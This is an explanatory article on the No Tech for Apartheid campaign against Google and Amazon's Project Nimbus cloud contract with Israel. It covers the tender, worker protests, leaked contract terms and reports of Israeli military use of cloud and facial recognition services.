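# The No Tech for Apartheid campaign against Google and Amazon's Project Nimbus contract with Israel

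## The Nimbus contract and the campaign against it

Project Nimbus is the Israeli government's programme for moving its computing into commercial data centres, and also the name of the $1.2 billion contract of 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply the service. Advocacy groups and Google and Amazon workers launched the No Tech for Apartheid campaign in October 2021 to get both companies to give up the contract. The campaign and the companies disagree about how the Israeli state, particularly its military, will use the technology, and about how far that use should concern the suppliers.

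### What a government buys when it buys cloud services

An organisation that runs its own computers has to buy enough of them for its busiest day, then house, cool, guard and eventually replace them. A cloud provider rents out parts of its large data centres over a network, so the customer pays only for what it uses. Israel's ministries had good reason to be interested, since average use of the government's own computing infrastructure was 2% in 2018, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's audit *Government Ministries' use of the Public Cloud* (2021). The audit also warned of risks to privacy and information security, and found about ten systems running in the cloud without the approval of the committee that should have vetted them.

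*Migrating the state into corporate clouds* (2024), a study of Nimbus documents and training sessions, describes several levels at which customers can rent cloud services. At the lowest level, a ministry rents storage and processing power and installs its own software. Higher up, the provider also supplies the operating system, and at the top it runs the finished program, much as Google runs Gmail. Each step up saves the ministry work but makes it more dependent on the provider. Every ministry signs up separately and gets a monthly bill in US dollars, at a government discount of 35 to 45%.

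AI tools also vary in how much the provider supplies. A customer can write its own models and use only the provider's processors, or have the provider's software train a model on the customer's data with almost no coding. It can also send pictures, video or sound to a ready-made model that detects faces, recognises objects, tracks motion or estimates sentiment. In one Google session that the study quotes, an audience member asked whether voice analysis could show that a person was lying. The presenter said he had no such system, but a colleague added that a customer with enough recordings could train one on Google's infrastructure.

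All of this applies to civilian and military customers alike. A health ministry might use image recognition to sort medical scans, and an army might run it on drone footage. An army may gain even more from rented capacity, since it needs much more computing when fighting starts. According to the study, intelligence agencies had used similar tools for decades before Nimbus. Nimbus makes them available to almost any government office.

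### How Google and Amazon won the tender

Nimbus began in 2019. On 21 April 2021 Israel's Finance Ministry announced that Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had beaten three other American companies, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, to supply the cloud itself. Orbach (2021), in *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners*, described the customers as the country's "public sector and military" and reported that Oracle and Microsoft had gone to court the week before to delay the announcement. The ministry valued the tender at 4 billion shekels ($1.2 billion). It announced the signing on 24 May, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021).

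The project had four phases, each with its own tender, as Solomon reported at the time in *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services*. Google and AWS won the first, for the cloud platform. The consultancy KPMG won the second, for a government strategy on moving to the cloud. In the third phase, dozens of smaller Israeli firms were to carry out the move. The fourth was meant to control usage and costs.

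The platform required six data centres inside Israel, three for each company and at least 25 kilometres apart. Until these opened, the companies would serve the government from Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany. The Times of Israel's *Amazon Web Services to open data centers in Israel in 2023* cites Finance Ministry officials as saying that the data would stay within the country's borders and under Israeli law. Google opened its Israeli cloud region in October 2022 and AWS followed in August 2023.

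The contract initially runs for seven years. Israel may extend it to as many as 23 years in total, according to Google's announcement, *Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services* (Daniels, 2021). Israeli officials said that after the first seven years, the state can bring in other suppliers or stop working with the current ones.

Daniels named healthcare, transportation and education as the fields that would benefit. Amazon (2021) listed ministries, municipalities and government-owned companies. Neither announcement mentions the military, but *Nimbus Tender*, the official project page of Israel's Government Procurement Administration, lists the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among the project's collaborators. The State Comptroller saw the IDF's inclusion as an advantage because it would pool national resources. Neither Israeli document describes what the military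 runs on Nimbus.

### The letter of 12 October 2021

Workers began organising in May 2021, when news of the contract coincided with 11 days of fighting in Gaza. Organisers told Field that ten to fifteen people at each company wrote to their executives and got no official response (*Google, Amazon face new protests over contract with Israeli government and military*, 2022). The two groups then found each other and had formed a joint committee by June.

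On 12 October the Guardian published their open letter. More than 90 Google workers and more than 300 Amazon workers had signed it, according to The Media Line's *Google, Amazon Employees Call to Cancel Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*. "We are anonymous because we fear retaliation," they wrote, in a passage that the Institute for Public Accuracy reproduced. Only three identified themselves publicly at first, including Ariel Koren, who resigned from Google the following year, and the Google engineer Gabriel Schubiner.

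The signers called on both companies to pull out of Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military. They also objected to contracts with the Pentagon, US immigration enforcement and American police, and wanted the companies to stop working for "any and all militarized organizations in the U.S. and beyond" (Common Dreams, *'A Huge Deal'*, 2021).

Higher counts soon circulated. MPower Change, a Muslim-led advocacy group, wrote of nearly 500 signers on the day of publication, and the campaign's launch statement a day later had more than 500. Koren then put the figure above 1,000, which the newspaper behind JTA's *Jewish employees play key role* could not verify. The count probably rose because people kept signing after the letter appeared. The breakdown by company is harder to explain. Arab News' *Google and Amazon employees call on tech businesses to end contracts* gave nearly 1,000 at Amazon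 and more than 600 at Google, whereas the organisers later told Field there were more than 480 at Amazon and more than 1,080 at Google. The totals are close, but the two accounts disagree about which company had more signers, so one of the breakdowns is probably wrong.

Even the highest count is a small share of the two workforces. Google's parent company had roughly 150,000 employees at the time, and Amazon had more than a million. Some colleagues actively opposed the organisers. The introduction to Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus Calling to Community* (2022), the workers' own account, mentions "extreme pushback by management and fellow workers". Anonymity makes it hard to judge how many others agreed with the letter but kept quiet.

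### The campaign and its models

More than 40 organisations launched No Tech for Apartheid on 13 October. The launch statement, Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers*, lists Jewish Voice for Peace, MPower Change and the digital rights group Fight for the Future first. Common Dreams (2021) also names the American Friends Service Committee, the Center for Constitutional Rights and the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions movement, among others.

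The campaign's most disputed claim is the one in its name, that Israel's treatment of Palestinians amounts to apartheid. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Israeli group B'Tselem have all reached that conclusion. Israel's government rejects the term as false and defamatory, and the US government has also rejected it.

Workers in the campaign write to executives, recruit colleagues and speak as the people whose labour the contract requires. By their own account, outside groups found the workers legal support and press contacts, and brought in endorsements. The groups also ran a petition that led almost 40,000 people to write to the companies' executives. Students take part by refusing jobs and internships at Google and Amazon. In 2022 the Alphabet Workers Union, with more than 1,100 members at Google, endorsed the campaign.

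The coalition has no single agreed list of demands. Its page, No Tech For Apartheid, calls on the chief executives to cancel Nimbus and "end all ties with Israeli apartheid". Waging Nonviolence (2022) reported that by September 2022 the demands to Google's executives also included relief funds for Palestinians, protection for workers' speech and a refusal of future defence contracts. Koren and Schubiner declined to tell JTA's reporter whether they wanted the companies to divest from Israel beyond Nimbus.

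The campaign's name follows "No Tech for ICE", the Latino advocacy group Mijente's campaign against technology companies' work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The more important precedent is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to enhance military drones. Thousands of Google employees protested against it in 2018, and Google said it would not renew the contract. According to Field, the contract could eventually have brought in up to $250 million a year. Bathool Syed, an Amazon content strategist who helped organise the Nimbus protests, also cited Amazon's one-year moratorium on selling facial recognition to police. Amazon announced the moratorium in June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so worker pressure was at most one of its causes.

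Maven is an encouraging but imperfect example for the campaign. Google let the Maven contract lapse, but the campaign is asking it to leave a signed seven-year deal whose terms, Israeli officials say, guarantee service even under boycott pressure. Schubiner himself thought that Google had learned from 2018 to be more protective of its military contracts. He told JTA that he did not know whether the demand to drop Nimbus was "fully achievable".

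### The workers' argument and the replies to it

In their account for the Tech Workers Coalition, the workers expected Israel to run its identification system for Palestinians on the new servers and to store camera footage, checkpoint photographs and biometric data there. They argued that this would make it easier to watch and criminalise civilians. On displacement, they pointed to the Israel Land Authority, a government body they accuse of confining Palestinian communities while Jewish settlements expand. The campaign claims on its page only that the cloud services "may be used" to help the authority. Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, went further at the launch, saying that the companies' technology powers Israeli drones and weaponry. The launch statement contains no evidence for this.

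Google says the protesters misrepresent the contract. Atle Erlingsson of Google Cloud told Field that it covers workloads, meaning the tasks and programs a customer runs, for ministries such as finance, healthcare, transportation and education. He denied that Google's work was aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" such as those of weapons programmes or intelligence agencies. Supporters in Israel also describe everyday benefits. The Israeli commentator Elkabetz, in The Media Line's *Google’s Project Nimbus a ‘Game-Changer’ for Israel*, talked about renewing passports and paying bills faster, and the Finance Ministry expected lower operating costs, according to AGBI.

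Google's reply answers the charge about surveillance better than the one about land. A land authority's database is a civilian workload, so the workers' fear about displacement stands even if Google's description is entirely accurate. The description also leaves room for military work that is neither classified nor connected with weapons. But in 2021 the workers were predicting harm, and although they could show what the tools were capable of, they had no documented case of harm through Nimbus.

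The workers then argue that people who build and sell a system share the blame for what it foreseeably does. They compare themselves to the Polaroid employees who found in the 1970s that their company was helping to produce South Africa's apartheid identity documents. Boaz Maoz, who ran Google Cloud in Israel, took a different view in *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done* (Orbach, 2021), saying that Google does not own or look at the state's data and that Israel alone decides what happens to it. He said Google listens to its employees, but their opinions "don't affect the way we run our business". Amazon says publicly that it offers its technology to all customers, wherever they are.

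The distinction has some merit. Polaroid's product went into the identity documents themselves, while an engineer who maintains a storage service for thousands of customers is far removed from any particular use of it. But Google's role goes somewhat beyond renting out infrastructure. In its announcement, it promised to help Israeli officials plan the move to the cloud and to train them.

The argument concludes that only refusal is a reliable safeguard. The workers argued that the companies had signed away any say over which Israeli institutions they serve, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises later leaks that describe a ban on suspending service. Maoz's assurance about privacy arguably supports the workers' case, because a provider that never looks at the data will struggle to notice misuse. He replied that the government had read Google's terms of service and that they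 did not contradict the contract.

A more practical objection is that refusal might achieve little. Three other companies wanted this work, and two of them went to court over it. If Google and Amazon left, Israel could turn to Oracle, whose chief executive, Safra Catz, had reportedly said that an employee unhappy about working with Israel was not worthy of a job at Oracle. Hospitals and schools would bear some of the disruption during the switch. The organisers' partial answer is to build links with workers at other companies, so that a replacement contractor would face the same resistance.

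Some critics of Nimbus ask for less than withdrawal. EFF, an American digital rights group, asked both companies to disclose the scope of their involvement and show evidence of due diligence. In 2021, Schubiner hoped that if the contract survived, the letter would at least push the companies towards more transparency and towards ethical standards for future data storage projects.

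## What the contract papers and internal documents show

Google has defended Nimbus in much the same words since at least 2022. It says the contract is "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. It also says the ministries using its cloud have agreed to its terms of service, including an acceptable use policy that forbids violating other people's legal rights. Contract papers and leaked company documents weaken both claims, especially the one about the terms of service.

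The claim about military work is hard to refute because of its phrasing. The version KQED quotes excludes only "highly sensitive or classified military workloads", and "not directed at" describes the contract's purpose, which need not limit how the customer uses the services. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described Nimbus simply as a request for proposals from Israel's Finance Ministry, but the ministry's announcement named "the defense establishment" among the intended users.

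### The Finance Ministry's account in 2021

When the ministry announced the signing in May 2021, reporters asked whether the companies could ever shut the service down. Zviel Ganz, a lawyer in the ministry's legal department, replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." He added that the contracts bar the companies from denying service to particular government entities, and that the ministry had considered such scenarios when it wrote the tender. The exchange appears in Communications Today's *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google*, a reprint of the Times of Israel's report. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, took its account of the briefing from the Times of Israel, so it does not independently confirm the exchange. Its article also names the Israel Land Authority among the agencies that Nimbus would serve.

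Each company also had to set up an Israeli subsidiary, subject to Israeli law, to build and run its data centres. If the American parent company wanted to cut off a ministry's service, it would presumably have to act through this subsidiary, which is answerable to Israeli courts.

Ganz spoke on the record for the customer, so he is a good source on how Israel understood the deal. The ban he described on refusing particular state bodies matters more here than the ban on boycotts. If Google cannot turn away an army or an intelligence agency, its statement about where the contract is directed can only describe what it expects. But Ganz was summarising tender requirements, and he did not say whether a company could suspend a single user who broke its rules.

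### The training materials of 2022

Little was known about what Google was supplying until Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist who directs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, found the address of a training portal in Israeli contracting documents. The portal was meant for Nimbus users, but anyone could open it. The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022) drew on the portal's slides and videos and reported that Israel was getting the full set of machine-learning tools on Google's cloud.

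The tools include face detection, automatic image sorting, object tracking and sentiment analysis, which purportedly detects emotion in pictures, speech or writing. Google's ready-made image model, Cloud Vision, can detect faces but does not identify people. But another tool, AutoML, lets customers train models on their own data for almost any purpose. They can then download these models and run them on cameras or phones in the field, where Google cannot monitor them.

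The tools did not always work well, so people under surveillance have reason to worry about the software's mistakes as well as its power. In one presentation, Cloud Vision analyzed a picture of the huge grinning face at the entrance to Luna Park, an amusement park in Sydney. It labeled the picture "place of worship" with 83% confidence and "amusement park" with 64%, and it rated the grin very unlikely to express any of the emotions on its list. In June 2022 Microsoft had said that it would stop offering emotion detection because it lacked a scientific basis.

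Most of the training material was standard for Google Cloud customers everywhere. The clearest military link is a reference to online courses for particular agencies, where the Ministry of Defense is the example. This suggests that someone expected to train defence staff, but The Intercept found no details of how they or anyone else would use Nimbus. Google did not respond to its request for comment.

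### Which terms of service apply

In the summer of 2024, Google told Wired and Time that ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service, and gave each magazine links to the public versions of those terms. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told employees the same at a meeting on 30 October. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) compared these assurances with the contract papers.

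The most important document is a 63-page overview of the contract that Israel had published on its procurement portal. According to the overview, Israel "adjusted" the suppliers' service agreements, and these Adjusted Terms of Service are "the only terms that shall apply". The government may also "make any use of any service" in a supplier's catalogue. A separate paper covers the Nimbus marketplace, where Israeli agencies can get other firms' software hosted by Google. It rules out restrictions of any kind there, "including 'permitted use' rules".

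The Intercept also obtained an email that the Google lawyer Edward du Boulay sent to executives on 10 December 2020, before the company won the contract. He wrote that Google would "need to accept a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He warned that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages over certain breaches.

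The overview is hard to dismiss because the customer published it, but nobody outside the deal can tell how far the adjusted terms differ from the ordinary ones. Google's statement is roughly right if the adjusted terms repeat most of its rules, but badly misleading if they drop the rules against causing harm. The Finance Ministry refused to release the adjusted terms, calling them confidential. Google's spokesperson, Atle Erlingsson, would not discuss them and repeated that the company had been very clear about what governs Nimbus.

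### The warnings before the signature

The same week, The New York Times reported on documents in which Google's lawyers, policy staff and consultants warned executives that Israel could use the company's services to facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank. They had prepared the documents about four months before Google announced the deal. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) advised Google not to supply AI tools to the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, according to *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, Deccan Herald's reprint of the Times report. Google had taken that approach in other countries but did not in Israel.

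BSR also wanted Google to write its AI principles into the contract. Google had adopted these after the Maven protests, and they ruled out weapons and surveillance until Google removed those prohibitions in February 2025. Israel did not add the principles to the contract, but it told Google that it could suspend customers who violated its terms of service or acceptable use policy. Google said it had followed a consistent review process that included checking compliance with the principles.

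The documents also show that Google expected $525 million in revenue from the Ministry of Defense between 2021 and 2028, compared with $208 million from the rest of the central government. Local authorities and health providers would help bring the total to $1.26 billion over seven years. The ministry would account for about 42% of that, making it the largest single customer in a deal that Google promotes by pointing to its civilian uses. The forecast does not specify what the ministry planned to run, and armies do a lot of routine computing.

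Google's own advisers warned of much the same danger that workers raised in their open letter nine months later. After that warning, the company went ahead without the main safeguards its consultants had recommended. The warning is not evidence that the harm occurred, since lawyers are paid to anticipate what could go wrong.

### Google's doubts about control

The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes that pre-signature assessment at greater length, and also quotes an internal report that Google staff wrote after the company won the bid. According to the assessment, Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software and would be "not permitted to restrict the types of services and information" that the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet, the domestic intelligence service)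 chose to move to the cloud.

The later report casts doubt on the acceptable use policy as a safeguard, even if it applies in full. Google's staff saw a "relatively low risk" of Israel breaking the policy, because they were thinking of a government posting harmful content such as sexual images or computer viruses. If Google's terms conflicted with Israel's requirements, the reading "most advantageous to the customer" would prevail.

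Under the internal papers, Nimbus covers only unclassified work from the defence ministry and Shin Bet, while a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, covers classified work. Google can therefore fairly say that Nimbus is not meant for classified workloads, but not imply that the contract is civilian. The existence of Natrolite does not settle whether Google does classified work for Israel, and the company did not answer The Intercept's question about its role in that contract.

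The papers also describe a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the state that they could not share with the rest of Google. The team would train with security agencies and join drills "tailored to specific threats". Its main purpose may be to protect the data centres, but Google's staff noted that the company offered no other country such an arrangement.

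Nimbus also has customers outside the ministries. Biddle (2024) reported in *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* that Israel's leading arms makers must use the two companies' clouds. The Intercept names one of them, the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries, as a Nimbus customer, and confirms the Israel Land Authority as another. The workers had correctly named the land authority as a likely beneficiary in 2021. The fact that these two bodies are customers does not show which programs they run on the cloud.

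Google's knowledge of the risks could matter in court. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a judge would ask whether Google "knew or should have known" that its software was enabling atrocities. The internal papers would help a plaintiff show that Google was aware of the risk, but not that its software played any part in a crime. Almost no precedent exists for holding a software supplier complicit in what an army does. Google declined to answer detailed questions and sent a statement it had used the year before.

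### The ban on suspending service

In October 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published the fullest account of the contract so far. The Guardian had obtained leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract, and reporters spoke to people familiar with the negotiations.

According to the leak, Google and Amazon cannot suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if their policies change or Israel's use violates their terms of service. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. A Finance Ministry analysis lists only three limits on Israel: it must not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. In a memo some months after the signing, officials wrote that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms to the contract.

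This contradicts the right of suspension in the documents the New York Times saw. The leak is probably stronger evidence, because it includes the finalised contract and matches what Ganz told reporters in 2021, whereas the Times described what Israel told Google during negotiations. The contract may also contain a right to suspend that other clauses override. The Finance Ministry still refuses to disclose the terms, and Google declined to tell the reporters which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

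Microsoft has separate contracts with Israel. In September 2025 it cut off the Israeli military's access to some of its products, after reporters revealed that the military had used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Under the leaked terms, Google and Amazon could not have done the same.

Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* (2025) gives an Israeli defence of the arrangement. The business newspaper regards such terms as typical when a state is a preferred customer, and it mentions an arbitration system for disputes. A government that moves essential services to a private cloud has good reason to fear that the supplier will suddenly withdraw. That fear would justify long notice periods and penalties for withdrawal, but it is less obvious why it would require protecting a single military unit that breaks the supplier's rules.

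### How the "wink" works

Israeli officials also worried about foreign courts. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can compel American cloud providers to hand over data stored abroad, and such orders often forbid the provider to tell the customer. The contract therefore requires the companies to alert Israel through a coded payment, officially called "special compensation", which became known as the "winking mechanism".

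Suppose that an Italian court orders Google to hand over Israeli data and to keep the order secret. By The Wire's account, these steps would follow:

1. Google gives the data to the Italian authorities.
2. It takes Italy's international dialling code, 39, and adds zeros to make a four-digit number, 3,900.
3. Within 24 hours of the transfer, it pays the Israeli government 3,900 shekels.
4. Israeli officials read the country from the amount.

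For an American order, the company would pay 1,000 shekels, since the US dialing code is 1. Globes gives 3,530 shekels for Ireland, whose code is 353. If a company concludes that the order forbids even this hint about the country, it pays 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), so Israel learns that someone has obtained its data but not who.

Former US prosecutors told the Guardian that the coded payments could breach the duty to keep an order secret. Other experts thought they might satisfy the letter of the law, if not its spirit. Israeli officials had noted that their demands "might collide" with US law and force a company to break either the contract or its legal obligations. Google's staff had identified a similar conflict in the internal papers from 2021, which mention a duty to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" foreign requests for data. Those papers support the broader claim about foreign investigations,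 but not the claim about coded payments.

Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its duty to keep binding orders confidential. The Finance Ministry called the suggestion that Israel makes companies break the law baseless. A company could truthfully deny illegal conduct if the clause exists but the company has never used it. Neither Google nor Amazon answered when asked whether it had ever sent such a payment.

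### Permission, capability and use

Arguments about Nimbus often confuse what the contract permits, what the tools can do and what anyone has done with them. For example, Israel's overview allows the government to use any service in the catalogue, and Google's training materials include object tracking. The Israeli army is therefore allowed to use Google's software to follow a car through drone footage, but this doesn't show that it has done so. Google's defenders can make the opposite mistake by treating a statement about the contract's purpose as a record of how the tools have been used.

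Evidence of use has to come from other sources, such as military files, usage records or people who ran the systems. The suppliers are unlikely to volunteer it. AWS says it has no "visibility" into its customers' workloads, and Google's staff expected to have very little. EFF acknowledged in 2026 that conclusive public evidence of abuses had not emerged for every company, but argued that waiting for it amounted to "willful blindness". In November 2026 the Guardian published documents of the kind that had been missing. According to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026), they show the Israeli army moving 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians by face recognition.

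## What is reported about Israeli military use

The 3.5 million photographs are the most specific example so far of what the Israeli military has put on an American company's cloud. Earlier reports rely on officials' public remarks and interviews with unnamed officers. Those reports cover several products, some of which the military did not get through Nimbus.

### What Israeli officials have said in public

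Wired reported in July 2024 that the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, one of the agencies behind Nimbus, had credited the project that February with helping Israeli forces in battle. The remark links Nimbus to the war by name but is too general to identify any program.

Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded Mamram, the unit that processes data for the whole military, gave a fuller account at a conference near Tel Aviv on 10 July 2024. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained a recording of her talk and used it in an investigation that August, which Responsible Statecraft reprinted as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*.

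Dembinsky said the military runs its own cloud on internal servers. She called it a "weapons platform" because it includes programs for marking bombing targets, watching live drone footage and directing fire. When the ground invasion of Gaza began in late October 2023, so many soldiers joined the system that it overloaded. The military switched on its spare servers and set up another data centre, but still needed more capacity and turned to civilian companies. Her slides showed the logos of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure.

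She said the "most important" advantage of these companies was their AI, and that working with them had brought "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. She did not say which services the military had bought or what it did with them. Microsoft is not a Nimbus supplier, so at least part of what she described must have come through other contracts. The military told the reporters that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from its internal cloud to the companies' servers.

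### Intelligence storage on Amazon's servers

The +972 investigation also draws on seven intelligence officials and on unnamed sources in the Defense Ministry, the arms industry and the three cloud companies. Three intelligence sources said that AWS provides Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate with a server farm, which the directorate uses to store material from the mass surveillance of Gaza's population. The directorate had billions of audio files, which take up far more space than text, and the military's own servers could not hold them all. It had used the AWS system since at least the end of 2022, though before the war officers did not consider it very useful for operations.

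One source described working with two screens, one connected to the military's private systems and the other to AWS, and placing "orders from Amazon" for information. The cloud was attractive because it held information even about people the military had not singled out for surveillance, which officers could find if they became interested in them. The military had previously deleted material that seemed useless in order to free up space, but with rented storage it could keep everything.

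Three sources who took part in attacks said that the AWS system provided "supplementary information" before a number of air strikes on suspected militants. Some of these strikes killed many civilians. But defence sources called the system's operational value "negligible" compared with that of the military's internal systems. In one case, officers used AWS to find out who was inside a large building where a senior Hamas member was hiding among hundreds of displaced and sick people. The military called off the strike because it did not know exactly where he was and feared further damage to Israel's image.

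These accounts come from people who say they used the system, so they are much better evidence than a list of what Amazon sells. The sources are anonymous, so their accounts are hard to check, but one named source broadly supports them. Anatoly Kushnir co-founded Comm-IT, an Israeli firm that helps military units move to the cloud. He said the most secret material and "the operational side" were not on the civilian cloud, but some intelligence was.

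The reporters could not confirm that the military had bought this storage through Nimbus. A defence source said that most new contracts between the military and cloud companies since the start of the war had gone through the Nimbus tender, but the military can also use Defense Ministry tenders or older contracts. Kushnir said Nimbus had contributed more indirectly, by creating large data centres under Israeli jurisdiction where security agencies could store information without worrying about foreign courts.

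The military was also planning Sirius, a separate cloud for classified systems that would have no connection to the internet. No technology company had signed that contract by August 2024. The military may have moved further to Amazon after Microsoft decided in 2025 to cut off some of its services. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that the military planned to transfer Palestinian phone calls it had intercepted from Microsoft's cloud to AWS.

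### Google Photos in Gaza

In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Israel was running a facial recognition program in Gaza. According to The Intercept (2024), the program used a tool from the Israeli contractor Corsight and the one built into Google Photos, a consumer photo storage service. The Lieber Institute, a law of war centre at the US military academy at West Point, attributes the program to Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The unit used tools such as Google Photos to identify Palestinians at checkpoints and to pick out faces in crowds and drone footage.

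Signs of such a program had appeared months earlier, on 23 November 2023, when the United Nations' humanitarian office reported that displaced Palestinians had to show their identity cards and go through what looked like a facial recognition scan. The Times reported that the program sometimes "wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants", as quoted in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). These errors led to wrongful detentions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*.

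This is some of the strongest evidence that facial recognition harmed people in Gaza, but it is weak evidence against Nimbus. Anyone can use Google Photos, so the unit did not need a government contract, and cancelling Nimbus would not by itself have stopped the unit from using it. The case may still raise a question about how Google enforces its own rules. Google's consumer terms presumably cover Google Photos, so the restrictions Israel negotiated for Nimbus would not have prevented the company from enforcing those terms.

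### The photographs uploaded for Rekognition

In a Guardian investigation published on 16 November 2026, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham used leaked documents and interviews with military sources. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, an IDF department called Rolling Stone sent the photographs to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv during the early months of the war. In early 2024, the department told Amazon it was uploading them to use Rekognition, the company's image-analysis service, for a facial recognition project.

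The department has the same name as the database it works with. NEWSru.co.il's *Guardian* (2026) describes the database as holding information about millions of Palestinians, including their identity-card photographs, relatives, work permits and checkpoint crossings. A soldier who matched a face to an entry could therefore learn these details as well as the person's name.

The upload was part of a larger transfer of sensitive intelligence to Amazon, which both NEWSru.co.il and Hürriyet Daily News describe as part of Nimbus. +972 could not establish such a close connection to the contract for Amazon's intelligence storage in 2024. The reports also fit the workers' prediction in 2021 that Israel would keep photographs and biometric data about Palestinians on the new servers.

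It is less clear where the photographs came from. After the ground invasion began, soldiers routinely photographed Palestinians at checkpoints in Gaza, including people displaced by Israeli air strikes. The introduction to ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026) describes some of the uploaded pictures as checkpoint photographs, but the article treats this as uncertain, and NEWSru.co.il reports that the journalists could not establish it. Knowing the source would help explain the project, because identity-card portraits come with names and the military could use them as a reference collection, while checkpoint pictures are more likely to show the people it wanted to identify.

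### How face matching works

Rekognition finds a face in a picture, maps its features, compares them with those of another face, and gives the pair a similarity score. Truzman (2026), in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, cites Amazon's warning that even a score of 99% does not guarantee a match. The score is the software's measure of how similar the two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person.

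The customer chooses a threshold, and the software reports only pairs of pictures that score above it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches with strangers who resemble the people the user is looking for, but the software then misses more real matches, especially if one picture is blurred or many years old. For public-safety uses, Amazon recommends a threshold of at least 99% and tells customers to have a person check the results before making a decision.

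Even a very small error rate can cause trouble when the software makes millions of comparisons. Suppose that soldiers scan 10,000 people at a checkpoint and compare each face with photographs of 1,000 wanted men. That makes 10 million comparisons. If the software wrongly matches one pair in a million, it will produce about ten false alarms. If five of the wanted men are in the crowd and the software finds them all, about two-thirds of the people it flags will still be innocent.

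Comparing the same 10,000 people with all 3.5 million photographs would produce about 35,000 false matches at that error rate. Soldiers could easily mistake one person for another, though not every false match would be a false accusation, because most people in such a collection would not be on a wanted list. The error rate is illustrative, and Rekognition's real rate would depend on the threshold and picture quality.

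### What remains unknown about the project

BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short summary of a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, says it is unclear whether the system ever became operational. The Jerusalem Post writes that the IDF used Amazon's Rekognition early in the war to identify hostages and suspected terrorists. Both accounts could be right if the military used Rekognition for smaller tasks but never put the larger system into use.

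The claim that the Israeli military used Rekognition to identify suspects is doubtful, and it is safer to treat it as unconfirmed. In Truzman's reading, the Guardian links Rekognition only to the search for hostages, and says that the military identified suspects with "facial recognition technology", without naming the product.

No accuracy figure for the project is public, and it is not known what threshold the military chose or whether anyone checked the matches. The documents do not show that Rekognition led to any particular arrest or detention, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. That entry in a register of AI incidents relies on a single news story, but the fuller accounts do not contradict it.

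The Guardian did not show the leaked documents in its article, as ynet points out, so outsiders have to rely on the reporters' reading of them. In their replies to the press, neither the IDF nor AWS denied the upload. The IDF told The Jerusalem Post that it would not discuss services or contracts connected with its operations. AWS told the Guardian that it had no "visibility" into the workloads customers run in its cloud and does not discuss customers without their consent. It denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, saying that customers regularly visit for briefings and meetings.

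AWS may well be unable to see what a customer does with its photographs. But if the leaked documents are accurate, Rolling Stone told Amazon what it intended to do, so Amazon could learn the purpose without inspecting anything. Amazon's reply does not address that notification. Amazon also would not need to see a customer's workloads to restrict a product. Workers now demand such a restriction on facial recognition in a petition that Herzallah (2026) shared, although the leaked Nimbus terms would forbid it.

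### HonestReporting's criticism

Truzman writes for HonestReporting, a group that criticises media coverage of Israel. He objects that the Guardian focused its story on Rekognition without explaining that the software gives a similarity score. He also argues that readers needed to know whether soldiers treated a match as a lead to investigate or as enough to detain someone.

His best point is about the civilians whom facial recognition wrongly flagged. The New York Times report that the Guardian cited about them covered the program that used Corsight and Google Photos. It shows what can go wrong when an army uses facial recognition in Gaza, but it is not evidence that Rekognition made similar mistakes.

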